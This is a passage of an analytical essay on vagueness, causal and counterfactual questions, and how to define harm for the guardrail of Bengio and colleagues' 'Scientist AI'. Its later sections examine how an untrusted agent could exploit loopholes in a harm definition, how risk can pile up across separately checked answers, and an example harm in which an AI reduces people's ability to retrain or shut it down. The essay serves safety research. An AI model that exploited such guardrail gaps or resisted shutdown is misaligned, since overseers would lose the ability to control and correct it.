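On Schiffer's view, the model would return four degrees of belief that add up to 1: an ordinary one and a vagueness-related one in the claim, and the same two in its negation. For the man who is 180 cm, the two vagueness-related degrees would each be 0.5 and the ordinary ones 0. For the man who is either 170 or 190 cm, the ordinary degrees would each be 0.5 and the vagueness-related ones 0.

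Schiffer never gives complete rules for combining these beliefs. MacFarlane took the rules that Schiffer seems to use in his examples and applied them to a person who might be bald and another who might be tall. The four numbers for "The first is bald and the second is tall" added up to 0.97. The problem about the shorter and taller men also applies to Schiffer's vagueness-related beliefs. MacFarlane still finds the basic idea compelling and hopes that someone will work it out properly.

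Field proposes something simpler. A person's belief in a claim and their belief in its negation can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall measures how strongly they think there is no fact of the matter. To calculate these beliefs, Field starts with an ordinary probability function P and adds the word "definitely":

**belief in *s* = P(definitely *s*)**

**belief in not-*s* = P(definitely not *s*)**

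The man who is 180 cm is neither definitely tall nor definitely not tall, so the belief that he is tall and the belief that he isn't are both 0. For the man who is 170 or 190 cm, both are 0.5. Belief in "Either he is tall or he isn't" is 1 for both men, so Field keeps ordinary logic but gives up the rule that belief in a statement and belief in its negation must add up to 1.

One weakness is that these two numbers don't show how close a borderline case is to being clear. If the borderline region runs from 175 to 185 cm, a man of 176 cm and a man of 184 cm both get 0 for "tall" and 0 for "not tall". "Definitely" is also vague. Field's system allows for people who are neither definitely tall, definitely not tall, nor definitely borderline, but it doesn't specify how many there are.

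### An output that separates vagueness from ignorance

None of the outputs that Bengio and colleagues describe would distinguish the two original men. One option is a classifier that returns "True" for probabilities near 1, "False" for those near 0, and "Unknown" for the rest, so it would return "Unknown" for both. The Predictor can also evaluate statements about the posterior itself, such as "The probability that he is tall is between 0.4 and 0.6", but this would be true for both men. Such intervals help to allow for the Predictor's own errors, which are separate from vagueness.

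The differences between the theories are clearer for a third man, who is equally likely to be 180 or 190 cm. He is a borderline case if he is 180 cm and clearly tall if he is 190 cm.

| Theory | Known to be 180 cm | 170 or 190 cm | 180 or 190 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown boundary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Smith's expected degree of truth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Range over acceptable cutoffs | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
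| Schiffer's beliefs that he is tall | vague 0.5 | ordinary 0.5 | ordinary 0.5, vague 0.25 |
| Field's beliefs that he is tall and not tall | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 |

From any of the last three rows, a user could tell whether measuring the man could help. Field's method may be the easiest to add to the Scientist AI, because it needs only ordinary queries. The Scaffold could query the Predictor for the probability that the man is definitely tall and the probability that he is definitely not tall, then subtract both from 1 to get the probability that he is a borderline case. For the third man, these three probabilities are 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The Predictor could learn to use "definitely" from the many people who say that someone is "definitely tall" or "sort of tall".

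Because "definitely" is vague, these numbers would be less reliable near the edges of the borderline region. They would still be more informative than a single 0.5. The system could also report the man's likely height, which is often what the user needs.

Another approach is to give the Predictor the man's exact height as context and measure how much uncertainty remains. The entropy formula for ambiguous questions works here too, with the height in place of the reading. Both original men start with 1 bit of uncertainty. Learning the height removes none of it for the first man and all of it for the second. The third man starts with 0.81 bits, and learning his height removes 0.31 bits on average.

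This works well for "tall" because everyone agrees that height is what matters. It is harder to apply to a word like "kind", since people disagree about which facts make someone kind. The remaining uncertainty could then come from vagueness or from a relevant fact that nobody thought to include.

### Moral and other contested claims

Bengio and colleagues' accuracy argument covers only claims with a determinate truth value, which many moral claims may lack. But the Predictor returns a number for every query it accepts, including "Torture is wrong".

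The meaning of this number would depend on a philosophical dispute. It could be an ordinary probability if there are moral facts, but no number is correct if moral sentences only express attitudes, as non-cognitivists believe. Schiffer holds a third position, that moral claims can be true but never determinately true. According to MacFarlane, this position covers even claims about torturing children for fun. Field's method can also represent the view that there is no fact about some evaluative questions, such as whether chocolate or coffee ice cream is better.

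A model could be uncertain about which of these views is right. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.4 that "Eating meat is wrong" has a determinate truth value, and a probability of 0.7 that the claim is true if it does. Field's format would then give

- 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 that it is determinately true
- 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 that it is determinately false
- 0.60 that it is neither

A single number would hide the 0.60 probability that the question has no answer. The system could report 0.28, or 0.7 if it ignored that possibility, or 0.58 if it split the 0.60 evenly between the two answers. A user might draw very different conclusions from these numbers, although they all come from the same beliefs.

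Even the three-part answer could suggest more knowledge than the model has. No observation would show whether 0.4 or 0.7 was well calibrated, and philosophers would dispute both. It would be safer for the model to withhold a probability for the moral claim itself and answer related questions that have determinate answers. For example, it could estimate how much pain a farming method causes and judge whether a principle the user states would forbid the method. It could also report what share of people think the method is wrong, as long as it presents this as a fact about opinion. The user would then have to decide which moral principles to accept.

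Sometimes people have to decide a borderline case anyway. A judge may have to rule on whether someone was driving while drunk, even if "drunk" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The philosopher Hrafn Asgeirsson, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, grants that a judge can't answer this question more reliably than anyone else. But a judge who understands what the legislature intended may be better placed to say whether the case *should* count as drunk driving. A model could help by providing evidence about the law's purpose. It shouldn't present the resulting judgment as a discovery about whether the driver was drunk. (The vagueness of "harm" raises similar problems for guardrails.)

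### How language models handle vague words

To judge how well a model uses vague words, researchers need to know how people use them. *TRAVELER* (2025), a test of reasoning about time, describes a survey in which English speakers rated how well expressions like "recently" fit an event, such as someone's birthday, that happened a given time ago. The type of event can also matter. For example, people might call a wedding three months ago recent but hesitate to say the same of a birthday. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) accounts for such differences.

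*VAQUUM* (2025) tested how models that process both images and text handle words such as "few" and "many". The researchers compared human judgments of statements about pictures with three kinds of model output: the probability of producing the statement, a score for the statement's accuracy, and a choice from a list. The models followed human judgments to some extent, and those trained to follow instructions generally did better. But how closely a model matched people depended on which output the researchers used. A Predictor that handles "many" well in one format might therefore handle it differently in another.

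*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) tested how Claude Haiku, a small model, acts on vague instructions by having it turn words for different intensities into numerical changes to a setting. The model kept the broad order of the words but often failed to distinguish between those with similar meanings. When the researchers told it the current setting, that influenced its choice more than the word did. Near the limits of what was possible, it switched between making the change, hedging and declining to act. Making its outputs more random spread out the numbers but did not restore a clear scale.

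The study covers one model in one setting. It hasn't yet compared the model with people, so we don't know whether they would distinguish the similar words any better than the model did.

The outputs in these two experiments don't distinguish vagueness from ignorance. If a model gives "There are many birds in this picture" a middling score, the number of birds may be a borderline case of "many", or the model may have failed to count them. A more direct test would describe to a model the man who is 180 cm and the man who is either 170 or 190 cm, then ask which one we would need to measure to find out whether he is tall.

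## Questions about actions and counterfactuals

The questions so far have mostly been about how the world is. People also ask what will happen if they do something, or what would have happened if they had acted differently. English often uses the same words for all of these.

*CRAwDAD* (2025) uses coffee and exam scores to illustrate three kinds of question: whether students who drink coffee tend to get higher scores, whether making students drink coffee would raise their scores, and whether a particular student who drank coffee would have scored lower without it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls these seeing, doing and imagining.

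Suppose a student's score is 50, plus 5 if they drink coffee, plus some points for preparation. Half of the students drink coffee, and preparation earns them 20 points on average. It earns the others only 10. Then

average(score | coffee) − average(score | no coffee) = 75 − 60 = 15

average(score | do(coffee)) − average(score | do(no coffee)) = 70 − 65 = 5

The first line compares students who chose to drink coffee with students who didn't. The second compares two interventions, written with do(). Giving everyone coffee wouldn't change how much they had prepared, so it would add only 5 points. "How much better do students do if they drink coffee?" could refer to either comparison, and a model that answered 15 would mislead a student deciding whether to buy coffee.

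### When a variable doesn't specify an action

Writing do() in front of a variable doesn't always produce a clear question. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) gives a hypothetical example in which researchers find that people with high cholesterol get more heart disease, and so recommend low-cholesterol diets. The researchers don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

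Suppose a person's risk rises by 1 percentage point for every 10 units of LDL and falls by 2 points for every 10 units of HDL. (These numbers are invented, and later drug trials have cast doubt on how much HDL itself protects people.) Then

change in risk = 0.1 × change in LDL − 0.2 × change in HDL

The effect of lowering total cholesterol by 20 units depends on how someone does it:

| How the total falls by 20 units | Change in risk |
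|---|---|
| LDL falls by 20 | −2 points |
| HDL falls by 20 | +4 points |
| Both fall by 10 | +1 point |
| LDL falls by 30 and HDL rises by 10 | −5 points |

So "What happens to the risk if we lower total cholesterol by 20?" has no single answer, even for someone who knows exactly how both kinds of cholesterol work. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes experiments that changed total cholesterol through diet. In some, raising the total increased heart disease, and in others it had the opposite effect.

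Applying do() literally gives yet another answer, for an intervention no doctor could carry out. In a model where total cholesterol is an effect of LDL and HDL, do(total = 180) changes neither of them, so the predicted change in risk is zero.

More data about totals wouldn't help either. In a numerical version by Spirtes and Scheines, a "medium" total means exactly one of HDL and LDL is high. Their figures imply that 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease, compared with 48% of the whole population. But setting someone's total to medium gives a risk of 10% if HDL is the high one and 80% if LDL is. In a related case from *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025), total cholesterol and heart disease are correlated, but no causal model of just those two variables is valid, whichever one it treats as the cause.

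Spirtes and Scheines consider four ways to answer such a question. A system could report the whole range of effects, average over the possible methods, reply "can't tell", or give one possible effect without any warning. They call the last option misleading and point out that a randomized trial would produce this kind of answer. The results of a trial of one diet would not show that another diet with the same effect on the total could do the opposite.

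The Scientist AI's Predictor returns one number, so it would have to average over the methods of lowering total cholesterol. Users can avoid this by naming the method, such as a particular drug. They don't need to name it when every method would have the same effect on the outcome, which is the condition that causal abstraction checks. For example, if both kinds of cholesterol raised the risk of heart disease by the same amount per unit, every way of lowering the total by 20 would have the same effect on that risk. The methods could still differ in their effects on other diseases, so questions about those diseases could still be ambiguous.

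### Does obesity shorten life?

Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, found the same problem in the question of how obesity affects death rates. Many studies had estimated this effect without specifying which interventions on body mass index (weight divided by height squared) they were comparing. People can lose weight through exercise, diet or liposuction, and these may affect their health differently. As an illustration, exercise might prevent 100,000 deaths a year among obese people, diet 50,000 and liposuction none. On this view, there is no single number of deaths that obesity causes.

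*Paper 1*, an online summary of the article, gives two assumptions that would justify a single estimate. One is that every method of losing weight has the same effect on mortality, which is unlikely to be true. The other is that the estimate describes a complex and probably infeasible intervention that would give obese people the same mix of influences on weight as people who aren't obese.

Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, object to the idea that a causal question makes sense only if it specifies an intervention. They argue that "exercise" is as underspecified as "obesity", since running, cycling and boxing may have different effects. Running itself includes sprinting and long-distance running, so one could always ask for more detail. In other cases the method hardly matters. Different drugs lower blood pressure in different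 ways, and lowering it is generally beneficial whichever drug a patient takes.

Their objection also covers causes that nobody can change. The movement of tectonic plates causes earthquakes, and high cholesterol caused heart disease before doctors had drugs to lower it. They quote Pearl, who wrote, "Surely we have causation without manipulation."

Both sides can be right, because they have different questions in mind. Vandenbroucke and colleagues distinguish looking for the causes of a problem from choosing a policy to solve it. For example, *Association Between Obesity and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, a review of studies that used inherited genetic differences, found support for the view that obesity contributes to type 2 diabetes and coronary artery disease, but could not determine whether drugs or lifestyle changes would reduce the harm. Zoh, Yu and colleagues (2023) say in *Causal models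 and causal modelling in obesity* that obesity researchers regularly conflate different meanings of "cause".

A latent-truth world model would process these researchers' papers, so it would have to distinguish "Obesity contributed to these deaths" from "Making these people thinner would have prevented their deaths". We can stop adding detail to the second claim once more detail no longer changes the answer much. The Scaffold could query the Predictor separately about running, cycling and boxing. If the answers were similar, "exercise" would be specific enough.

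### What would have happened

Counterfactual questions are about a particular case in which we already know what happened. Suppose Ana drank coffee and scored 80 on an exam with a pass mark of 70. Would she have passed without the coffee?

In David Lewis's account from the 1970s, "If A had been true, C would have been true" is true if C is true in the possible worlds where A is true that are most similar to ours. The answer depends on which similarities count most. Lewis usually favored worlds that match ours until shortly before A and then diverge through a small violation of the laws of nature. In such a world, Ana prepares for the exam exactly as she really did, but doesn't drink the coffee.

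Pearl turns this kind of reasoning into a calculation with three steps:

1. Infer the background from what happened. Ana's score was 80 = 50 + 5 + preparation, so her preparation was worth 25 points.
2. Change the variable. Set coffee to "no" and leave everything that doesn't depend on it unchanged.
3. Predict the result. Without coffee, Ana would have scored 50 + 0 + 25 = 75, so she would have passed.

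The first step is what distinguishes this from an ordinary question about an intervention. Banning coffee would give the average student 65, which is a fail, but we know that Ana prepared more than most. When the evidence *e* doesn't fully settle the background *u*, the calculation averages over the possibilities:

**P(*y* would have happened under *x* | *e*) = Σᵤ P(*u* | *e*) × P(*y* | do(*x*), *u*)**

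But English speakers don't always hold the background fixed. A friend who knows that Ana drinks coffee only when she has been revising might say, "If she hadn't drunk coffee, she would have failed, because that would have meant she hadn't revised." Philosophers call this a backtracking reading, since it changes the past to explain the change in coffee. If Ana had prepared only as much as the average student who skips coffee, she would have scored 60. So the answer to "If Ana hadn't drunk coffee, would she have passed?" depends on whether we hold her preparation fixed.

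Sometimes we can't hold everything else fixed. Vandenbroucke and colleagues quote the epidemiologist VanderWeele, who finds it easier to imagine changing a patient's pill and keeping the rest of the universe the same than to imagine doing so with yesterday's temperature, changed from 40 degrees to 30. If someone asks whether the beach would have been busy at 30 degrees, the answer might be yes under a clear sky and no in the rain, and either could have brought the lower temperature. Pearl's second step doesn't determine which weather to assume, because "30 degrees" doesn't specify the rest of the weather, just as "total cholesterol" doesn't specify LDL and HDL.

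A query can also be misread because of its format. In standard notation, facts listed next to a do() describe the world after the intervention. If the query was "Ana passes, given that she scored 80 and do(no coffee)", the correct answer would be 1, because 80 is a pass. But the user meant the 80 as evidence about her preparation in the real world. A safer query would be "Ana would have passed if she had prepared just as much but not drunk coffee." Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to handle interventions on released predictions but do not require it to handle counterfactuals, although their causal models contain the mechanisms and background noise that Pearl's steps need.

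### Questions about the system's own answers

The Scientist AI has to predict the effects of its own answers, since publishing a forecast can change the event it is about. Write Q̃(*y* | *x*) for the answer that the system releases to the query about *y* given *x*. Requirement 3.28 says that training must teach the Predictor to answer queries such as

Q(*y* | *x*, do(Q̃(*y* | *x*) = *q*))

This is the probability of *y* if the system releases the number *q*. The Predictor can also estimate what would happen if the system released "noprediction" instead, and the guardrail compares the two cases when it checks for harm.

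These interventions are much better defined than lowering cholesterol. The released answer is either one number with a fixed precision or "noprediction", so it has no hidden parts that could change in different proportions. The Scaffold's code also performs the intervention directly by releasing that answer.

Bengio and colleagues also specify most of what to hold fixed. As in the earlier example of a bank failure, releasing an answer can affect only the future, which rules out backtracking. An observer who saw the system release 0.9 for "The bank will fail" could infer that the bank was probably already in trouble, but the intervention do(Q̃ = 0.9) gives no such evidence.

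Even so, "Will the bank fail?" can have several correct answers. Bengio and colleagues want the released number to remain the Predictor's own estimate after allowing for the effect of releasing it:

*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, do(Q̃(*y* | *x*) = *q*))

Suppose the bank has a 0.1 chance of failing if the system releases no forecast, and a 0.1 + 0.5*q* chance if it releases a forecast of *q*. Releasing a forecast of 0.1 would raise the chance to 0.15, making the forecast wrong. The only consistent forecast is 0.2, because 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. A user who wanted to know what the risk would be without a forecast should get 0.1, but giving them that answer could change the risk.

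There may also be more than one consistent forecast. If any forecast above 0.5 would cause a panic and raise the chance of failure to 0.9, while any lower forecast would leave it at 0.1, then both 0.1 and 0.9 would be accurate. The Scaffold has to choose between them by explicit, audited criteria, such as which one leads to less predicted harm. In other cases no forecast is consistent, and the Scaffold can pick the one that comes closest to being so.

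Information about who will read the number and what they will do with it has to come from the context the Scaffold supplies. This typically includes the query's own context, but the history of earlier queries is optional. Without that history, the Predictor might lack the information that an answer completes a plan the user has been assembling one question at a time. If the Scaffold also shows the user the Explainer's statements, an intervention that sets only the number doesn't include their effect.

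What happens after "noprediction" can be just as unclear. The user might ask another AI system or guess, whereas Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option and leads to inaction by default.

They also leave the rule for answering all other queries unchanged. A different wording counts as a different query, so the user may still be able to ask whether the bank will become insolvent. If the system answers that question, withholding the first answer makes little difference.

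The Predictor must learn what do() means in these queries, but ordinary writing contains few examples of it. Bengio and colleagues suggest generating practice statements from parts of causal models. They also suggest setting up simple situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome, then adding the results to the training data. Their formal language doesn't yet include do() statements, which they leave for later work.

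### From English to a formal causal question

CLadder (2023) is the best-known test of whether language models can handle causal questions in English. It generates a causal graph and some probabilities, describes them in English, and calculates the answer to a yes-or-no question about them. *CRAwDAD* used a version with 10,112 questions about observations, actions and counterfactuals. Some questions use nonsense words, as in "zory affects gwet", so that models can't rely on prior knowledge of the subject. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a model has to extract the causal concepts from the English and then apply causal inference to them.

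*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that in 2023 GPT-3.5 scored 52.2% on CLadder and GPT-4 scored 62.0%, where guessing would give about 50%. Recent reasoning models regularly score above 90%. But *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can do well on CLadder without reasoning about causes. For example, many questions about the effect of an action list two probabilities first, and a model can answer by checking which is larger and whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". A simple statistical classifier trained on superficial features of the text reached 87%.

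Clarke and colleagues then removed the description of the causal graph and the background conditions, which a model needs to solve the questions properly. The scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Models that did well on CLadder performed no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer test with similar questions. Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of it in their training data, though nobody outside the companies can check this. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that models can translate causal questions from English.

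Wording may matter most for questions that depend on causal structure. *Vernier* (2026) compared accuracy on two wordings of CLadder questions. For both Qwen models, the gap was smallest for questions about observations and larger for interventions and counterfactuals, though the test included only 200 questions.

Models make different kinds of mistake on counterfactuals. In selected results from *CausalT5k* (2026), GPT-5.2 answered 59.5% correctly, while the older GPT-4 Turbo answered 71.5%. GPT-5.2 hedged too much in 15% of cases, often giving no definite answer when the description settled the question. GPT-3.5 rarely hedged but invented causal mechanisms in 27.5% of cases. A Predictor that hedged like GPT-5.2 would give middling probabilities to counterfactuals with clear answers, and a user could mistake these for real uncertainty.

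Other tests use data analysis, where the model must work out which causal quantity a researcher wants. In Zhang, Parra and colleagues' *CausalVerify* (2026), 15.5% of 426 analyses that ran without an error still failed verification, so working code doesn't show that a model has answered the intended question.

In *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026) scored the translation separately from the calculation. They tested GPT-5.3 on 174 questions in English, with real datasets from published research and textbooks. One question was about how voting in one election affected voting in the next, but only for people whose turnout in the first had changed because of a mailing. The effect could differ for everyone else, so a model that ignored this condition would estimate the wrong quantity.

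GPT-5.3 chose the right general method for 81.0% of the questions and the right causal quantity for 74.7%, but got every part of the specification right for only 37.9%. Some of the errors that lowered this last figure may not matter much, such as using the wrong technical name for an effect. The model's numerical estimate fell within the reference answer's 95% confidence interval for 83.3% of the questions.

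Other errors came from misreading the question. In 24 cases, all from one textbook dataset about home visits to families, GPT-5.3 treated the study as a randomized trial, although the description didn't mention random assignment. Sawarni and colleagues think the word "assignment" in the question caused this error. The model therefore specified no adjustment for the 25 background factors, such as birth weight, that the reference answer included. Someone who saw only the final estimate might miss the mistake, but could catch it if the system also showed the formal question it had answered.

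## Defining harm for a system that blocks risky outputs

Before the Scientist AI releases an answer, its guardrail checks whether releasing it would make some harmful event more likely. The result depends on how the designers describe that event and how the Predictor interprets their description.

### The guardrail rule

Bengio and colleagues have the designers specify a harmful event, H, as a true-or-false statement like any other query. In one of their examples, H is true if the system has taken actions that meaningfully reduce people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. In another, H is true if a single person or organization gains economic, computational or political resources beyond a set threshold.

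The Predictor then estimates two probabilities using do() queries:

- *p*₁ = Q(H | *c*, do(Q̃(*y* | *x*) = *q*)), the probability of H if the system releases the number *q*
- *p*₀ = Q(H | *c*, do(Q̃(*y* | *x*) = noprediction)), the probability of H if it abstains

Here *c* is the context that the Scaffold supplies. The rule compares the log-odds of H in the two cases:

**increase = max(0, log[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] − log[*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)])**

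The system withholds the answer if the increase is at least α, a threshold the designers choose. With natural logarithms, an increase of 0.69 means releasing the answer doubles the odds of H.

Log-odds give more weight to changes in small risks. A rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as 2.3, but a rise from 50% to 50.9% counts as only 0.04. Without a limit, this would make the rule too sensitive to negligible risks, because a rise from one in a billion to one in a hundred million also counts as 2.3. Bengio and colleagues keep the probabilities between ε and 1 − ε to avoid infinite log-odds, which also solves this problem. If ε is one in a million, both of those risks count as one in a million, so the increase is zero.

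Because the increase can never be negative, α has to be above zero. At zero, the rule would withhold every answer, including those that make H less likely.

### Can an imperfect definition be enough?

Bengio and colleagues regard the choice of H as a value judgment that people should make. They concede that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". A system searching hard for a way to reach its goal without technically causing H will tend to find harms the definition leaves out.

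They argue that an imperfect H is enough for their purposes because H affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. Training never rewards the Predictor for causing or avoiding H, so it gives the Predictor no incentive to look for gaps in the definition. The posterior can also include several interpretations of H, so a hazardous interpretation can count toward the estimated risk.

The argument about training is reasonable for the Predictor, but other parts of a system can also search. The Scaffold may call an untrusted AI agent and use the guardrail to check its proposals. Suppose the wording of H misses one in every 1,000 harmful plans. If an agent independently generated 1,000 harmful plans, there would be a 63% chance that H missed at least one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) lists a related open problem: how to ensure that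 the agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. An imperfect H is therefore a bigger problem when the guardrail screens an agent's plans than when it screens answers to ordinary questions.

The safety analysis covers only the harm that H describes. Its main theorem limits the chance that training produces a Predictor whose guarded answers raise the log-odds of H too much. If H includes only deaths, a Predictor whose answers bankrupt thousands of people can still count as safe.

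In Bengio and colleagues' example of a mental-health chatbot, severely harming 100 healthy users would require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of possible Predictors made any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^(−20,000). (The theorem doesn't assume independence.) But if the designers' definition of severe harm left out emotional dependence on the chatbot, the guardrail could approve 10,000 messages that create such dependence without making a single error about H. A misreading of H shared by all the checks could have the same effect.

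### Average risk or worst reading

Suppose a climber asks how likely a mountain route is to be free of snow on Saturday, and H is "The climber suffers serious harm". On a broad reading, serious harm includes any injury that needs a doctor. On a narrow reading, it includes only death and permanent disability. The Predictor gives the broad reading a weight of 0.2 and the narrow one 0.8. If the system releases its answer, the risk is 30% on the broad reading and 1% on the narrow one. The average is

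0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.068

To keep the first comparison simple, suppose the system withholds an answer when the risk itself reaches a threshold:

| Threshold | Likeliest reading (1%) | Average (6.8%) | Worst reading (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | withhold | withhold | withhold |
| 5% | release | withhold | withhold |
| 10% | release | release | withhold |
| 40% | release | release | release |

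The average over readings and the worst reading lead to different decisions for any threshold above 6.8% and up to 30%. Bengio and colleagues' rule uses the average because the Predictor's answer is meant to match the posterior, which already averages over readings.

Using the average makes sense if a harm matters equally whichever reading the designers meant. But if they meant the broad reading, the true risk is 30%, and the average understates it by more than a factor of four. Using the worst reading avoids this error but can make the system useless. If one possible reading of "serious harm" includes minor disappointments, the system would withhold almost everything. A cautious rule therefore needs a way to exclude implausible readings.

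### The Bayesian oracle bound

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues studied this choice for theories about the world. They imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If the committee averages its members' estimates of a risk, the other members may outweigh the correct one. The highest estimate can't be below the correct member's, so it is an upper limit on the true risk. Their paper extends this idea to theories that are not equally plausible.

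Its first result chooses the theory τ that maximizes

P(τ | data) × P(H | τ)

Consider the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted risk. With enough data, the true risk is no higher than the risk this theory predicts, because the true theory eventually becomes the most probable one, and another theory can then have a larger product only if it predicts a higher risk. The result assumes that the true theory is on a countable list of candidates and starts with a probability above zero. It also assumes that no two theories make identical predictions and that the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It doesn't specify how much data is enough.

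The second result drops the last two assumptions. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. (This α is different from the threshold in the guardrail rule.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds at every step:

**true risk ≤ highest risk predicted by any theory kept**

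This requires α to be smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability.

We can apply both rules to the climber by treating the two readings as theories. The first rule picks the broad reading, because 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 is larger than 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. The second keeps the broad reading whenever α is at most 0.2, in which case both rules give a risk estimate of 30%.

For questions of meaning, the second result is more useful, since two readings of H may fit all the data equally well. In the paper's example, H could mean that harm has occurred or that someone has recorded that it has. The two meanings predict the same data while the records are accurate. If the recording process fails, the second meaning starts to fit the data better, because the data are the records. But with a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both meanings until the first failure. If tampering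 with the records counts as harm under the first meaning, the guardrail could block the action that would cause that failure.

If none of the candidate theories contains the designers' intended meaning of H, the highest estimate may still be too low to be a valid bound.

### What the caution costs

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden pattern determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of these features that are present. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so an agent that pursues high rewards also makes explosions more likely. Episodes last at most 25 steps.

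There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible patterns, all equally likely at first. For the second bound to hold with 95% probability, α must be below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005. Even very improbable patterns can then cause an action to be blocked.

The experiment ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail. When α was close to zero, the second rule rejected almost every action, which kept both explosions and rewards low. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The first rule was about as conservative as the second with a low α, although the experiment violated the first rule's assumptions of independent data and distinct theories.

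The average-risk guardrail prevented all explosions when its threshold was low, so the experiment doesn't show that a guardrail using a cautious maximum is always better than one using an average with a low threshold. The experiment also defined harm exactly, as a reward above a known number, so it tested the guardrails under uncertainty about the world, not about what "harm" means.

Even a guardrail given the true pattern let many explosions happen when it allowed actions with a risk of up to 10% each. Twenty-five actions with a 10% risk each would cause at least one explosion 93% of the time. The Scientist AI's rule has a similar weakness because it checks each answer separately. If α is 0.5 and 20 answers each raise the log-odds of H by 0.3, the system releases all of them. If these increases add up, the log-odds rise by 6, which raises a risk of 0.1% to about 29%.

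Bengio and colleagues recognize this problem. Their safety argument separately assumes that the total increase in risk over a deployment stays within a limit, and they suggest dividing a risk budget among the released answers. This would require estimating how the effects of different answers combine.

### Harm that would happen anyway

The climber example has so far used only the risk if the system answers, but the rule also uses the risk if the system abstains. If the climber would stay at home without an answer, the risk under abstention might be 0.1% on both readings. Releasing the answer would then raise the average risk from 0.1% to 6.8%, an increase of 4.29 in log-odds.

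Now suppose the climber will go anyway, but a favorable answer would persuade them to carry less safety equipment. On the broad reading, the risk is already 28% if the system abstains:

| Reading | Risk if the system abstains | Risk if it answers | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 28% | 30% | 0.10 |
| Narrow | 0.1% | 1% | 2.31 |
| Average | 5.68% | 6.8% | 0.19 |

With α at 0.69, the system now releases the answer, although the answer makes death or permanent disability ten times more likely. Including the broad reading, which has a high background risk, lowers the measured increase from 2.31 to 0.19. Bengio and colleagues say that covering a hazardous reading raises the measured increase toward withholding "on its own", but in this example including the broad reading has the opposite effect.

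Choosing the reading with the highest risk would make this worse, because the broad reading's increase is only 0.10. A better rule would calculate the increase separately for each plausible reading and withhold the answer if any increase reached α. The Scaffold could do this by giving the Predictor an unambiguous version of H for each reading.

Subtracting the background risk still generally makes sense. Otherwise, the system would refuse nearly every question from people doing something dangerous, even when its answer made no difference to the risk. But this works only if abstaining is a reasonable baseline. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis. For example, a patient who can't find out whether two drugs interact may take them together.

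### Worse than what?

Many philosophers also define harm by comparison. On the most widely accepted account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. Write *y* for the actual outcome, *y*\* for an outcome that a chosen default action might have had, and U for how good an outcome is for the person. Then

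**harm = Σ P(*y*\* under the default | what happened) × max(0, U(*y*\*) − U(*y*))**

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *y*\*. Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but only treatment 2 kills people who would have lived without it:

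| | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment | Net gain in survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 30% | 0% | 30 points |
| Treatment 2 | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

If H is "The patient dies", the Scientist AI's rule can't distinguish between these treatments. The probability of H falls from 50% to 20% with either treatment, so the measured increase is zero. The designers could instead define H as "The patient dies but would have lived without treatment", which has a probability of 10% for treatment 2 and zero for treatment 1. But the Predictor would then need to answer counterfactual questions, which Bengio and colleagues don't require.

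The distinction can matter in practice. Richens and colleagues applied their formula to a model of trial data on the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, measuring harm relative to taking no drug. A lower dose reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%, compared with the dose that had the largest average effect.

This definition can miss harm, depending on the choice of default. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a doctor who prescribes a drug that causes a rare allergic reaction far worse than the patient's original illness. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, and the doctor did so, the action matches the default and the formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default should depend on the question, and that "no treatment" is the natural default for asking whether the drug hurt the patient. That works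 for a person examining a single case, but a guardrail needs a rule for choosing defaults before the cases arise.

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. On their definition, an event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The person ends up below the default level.
2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

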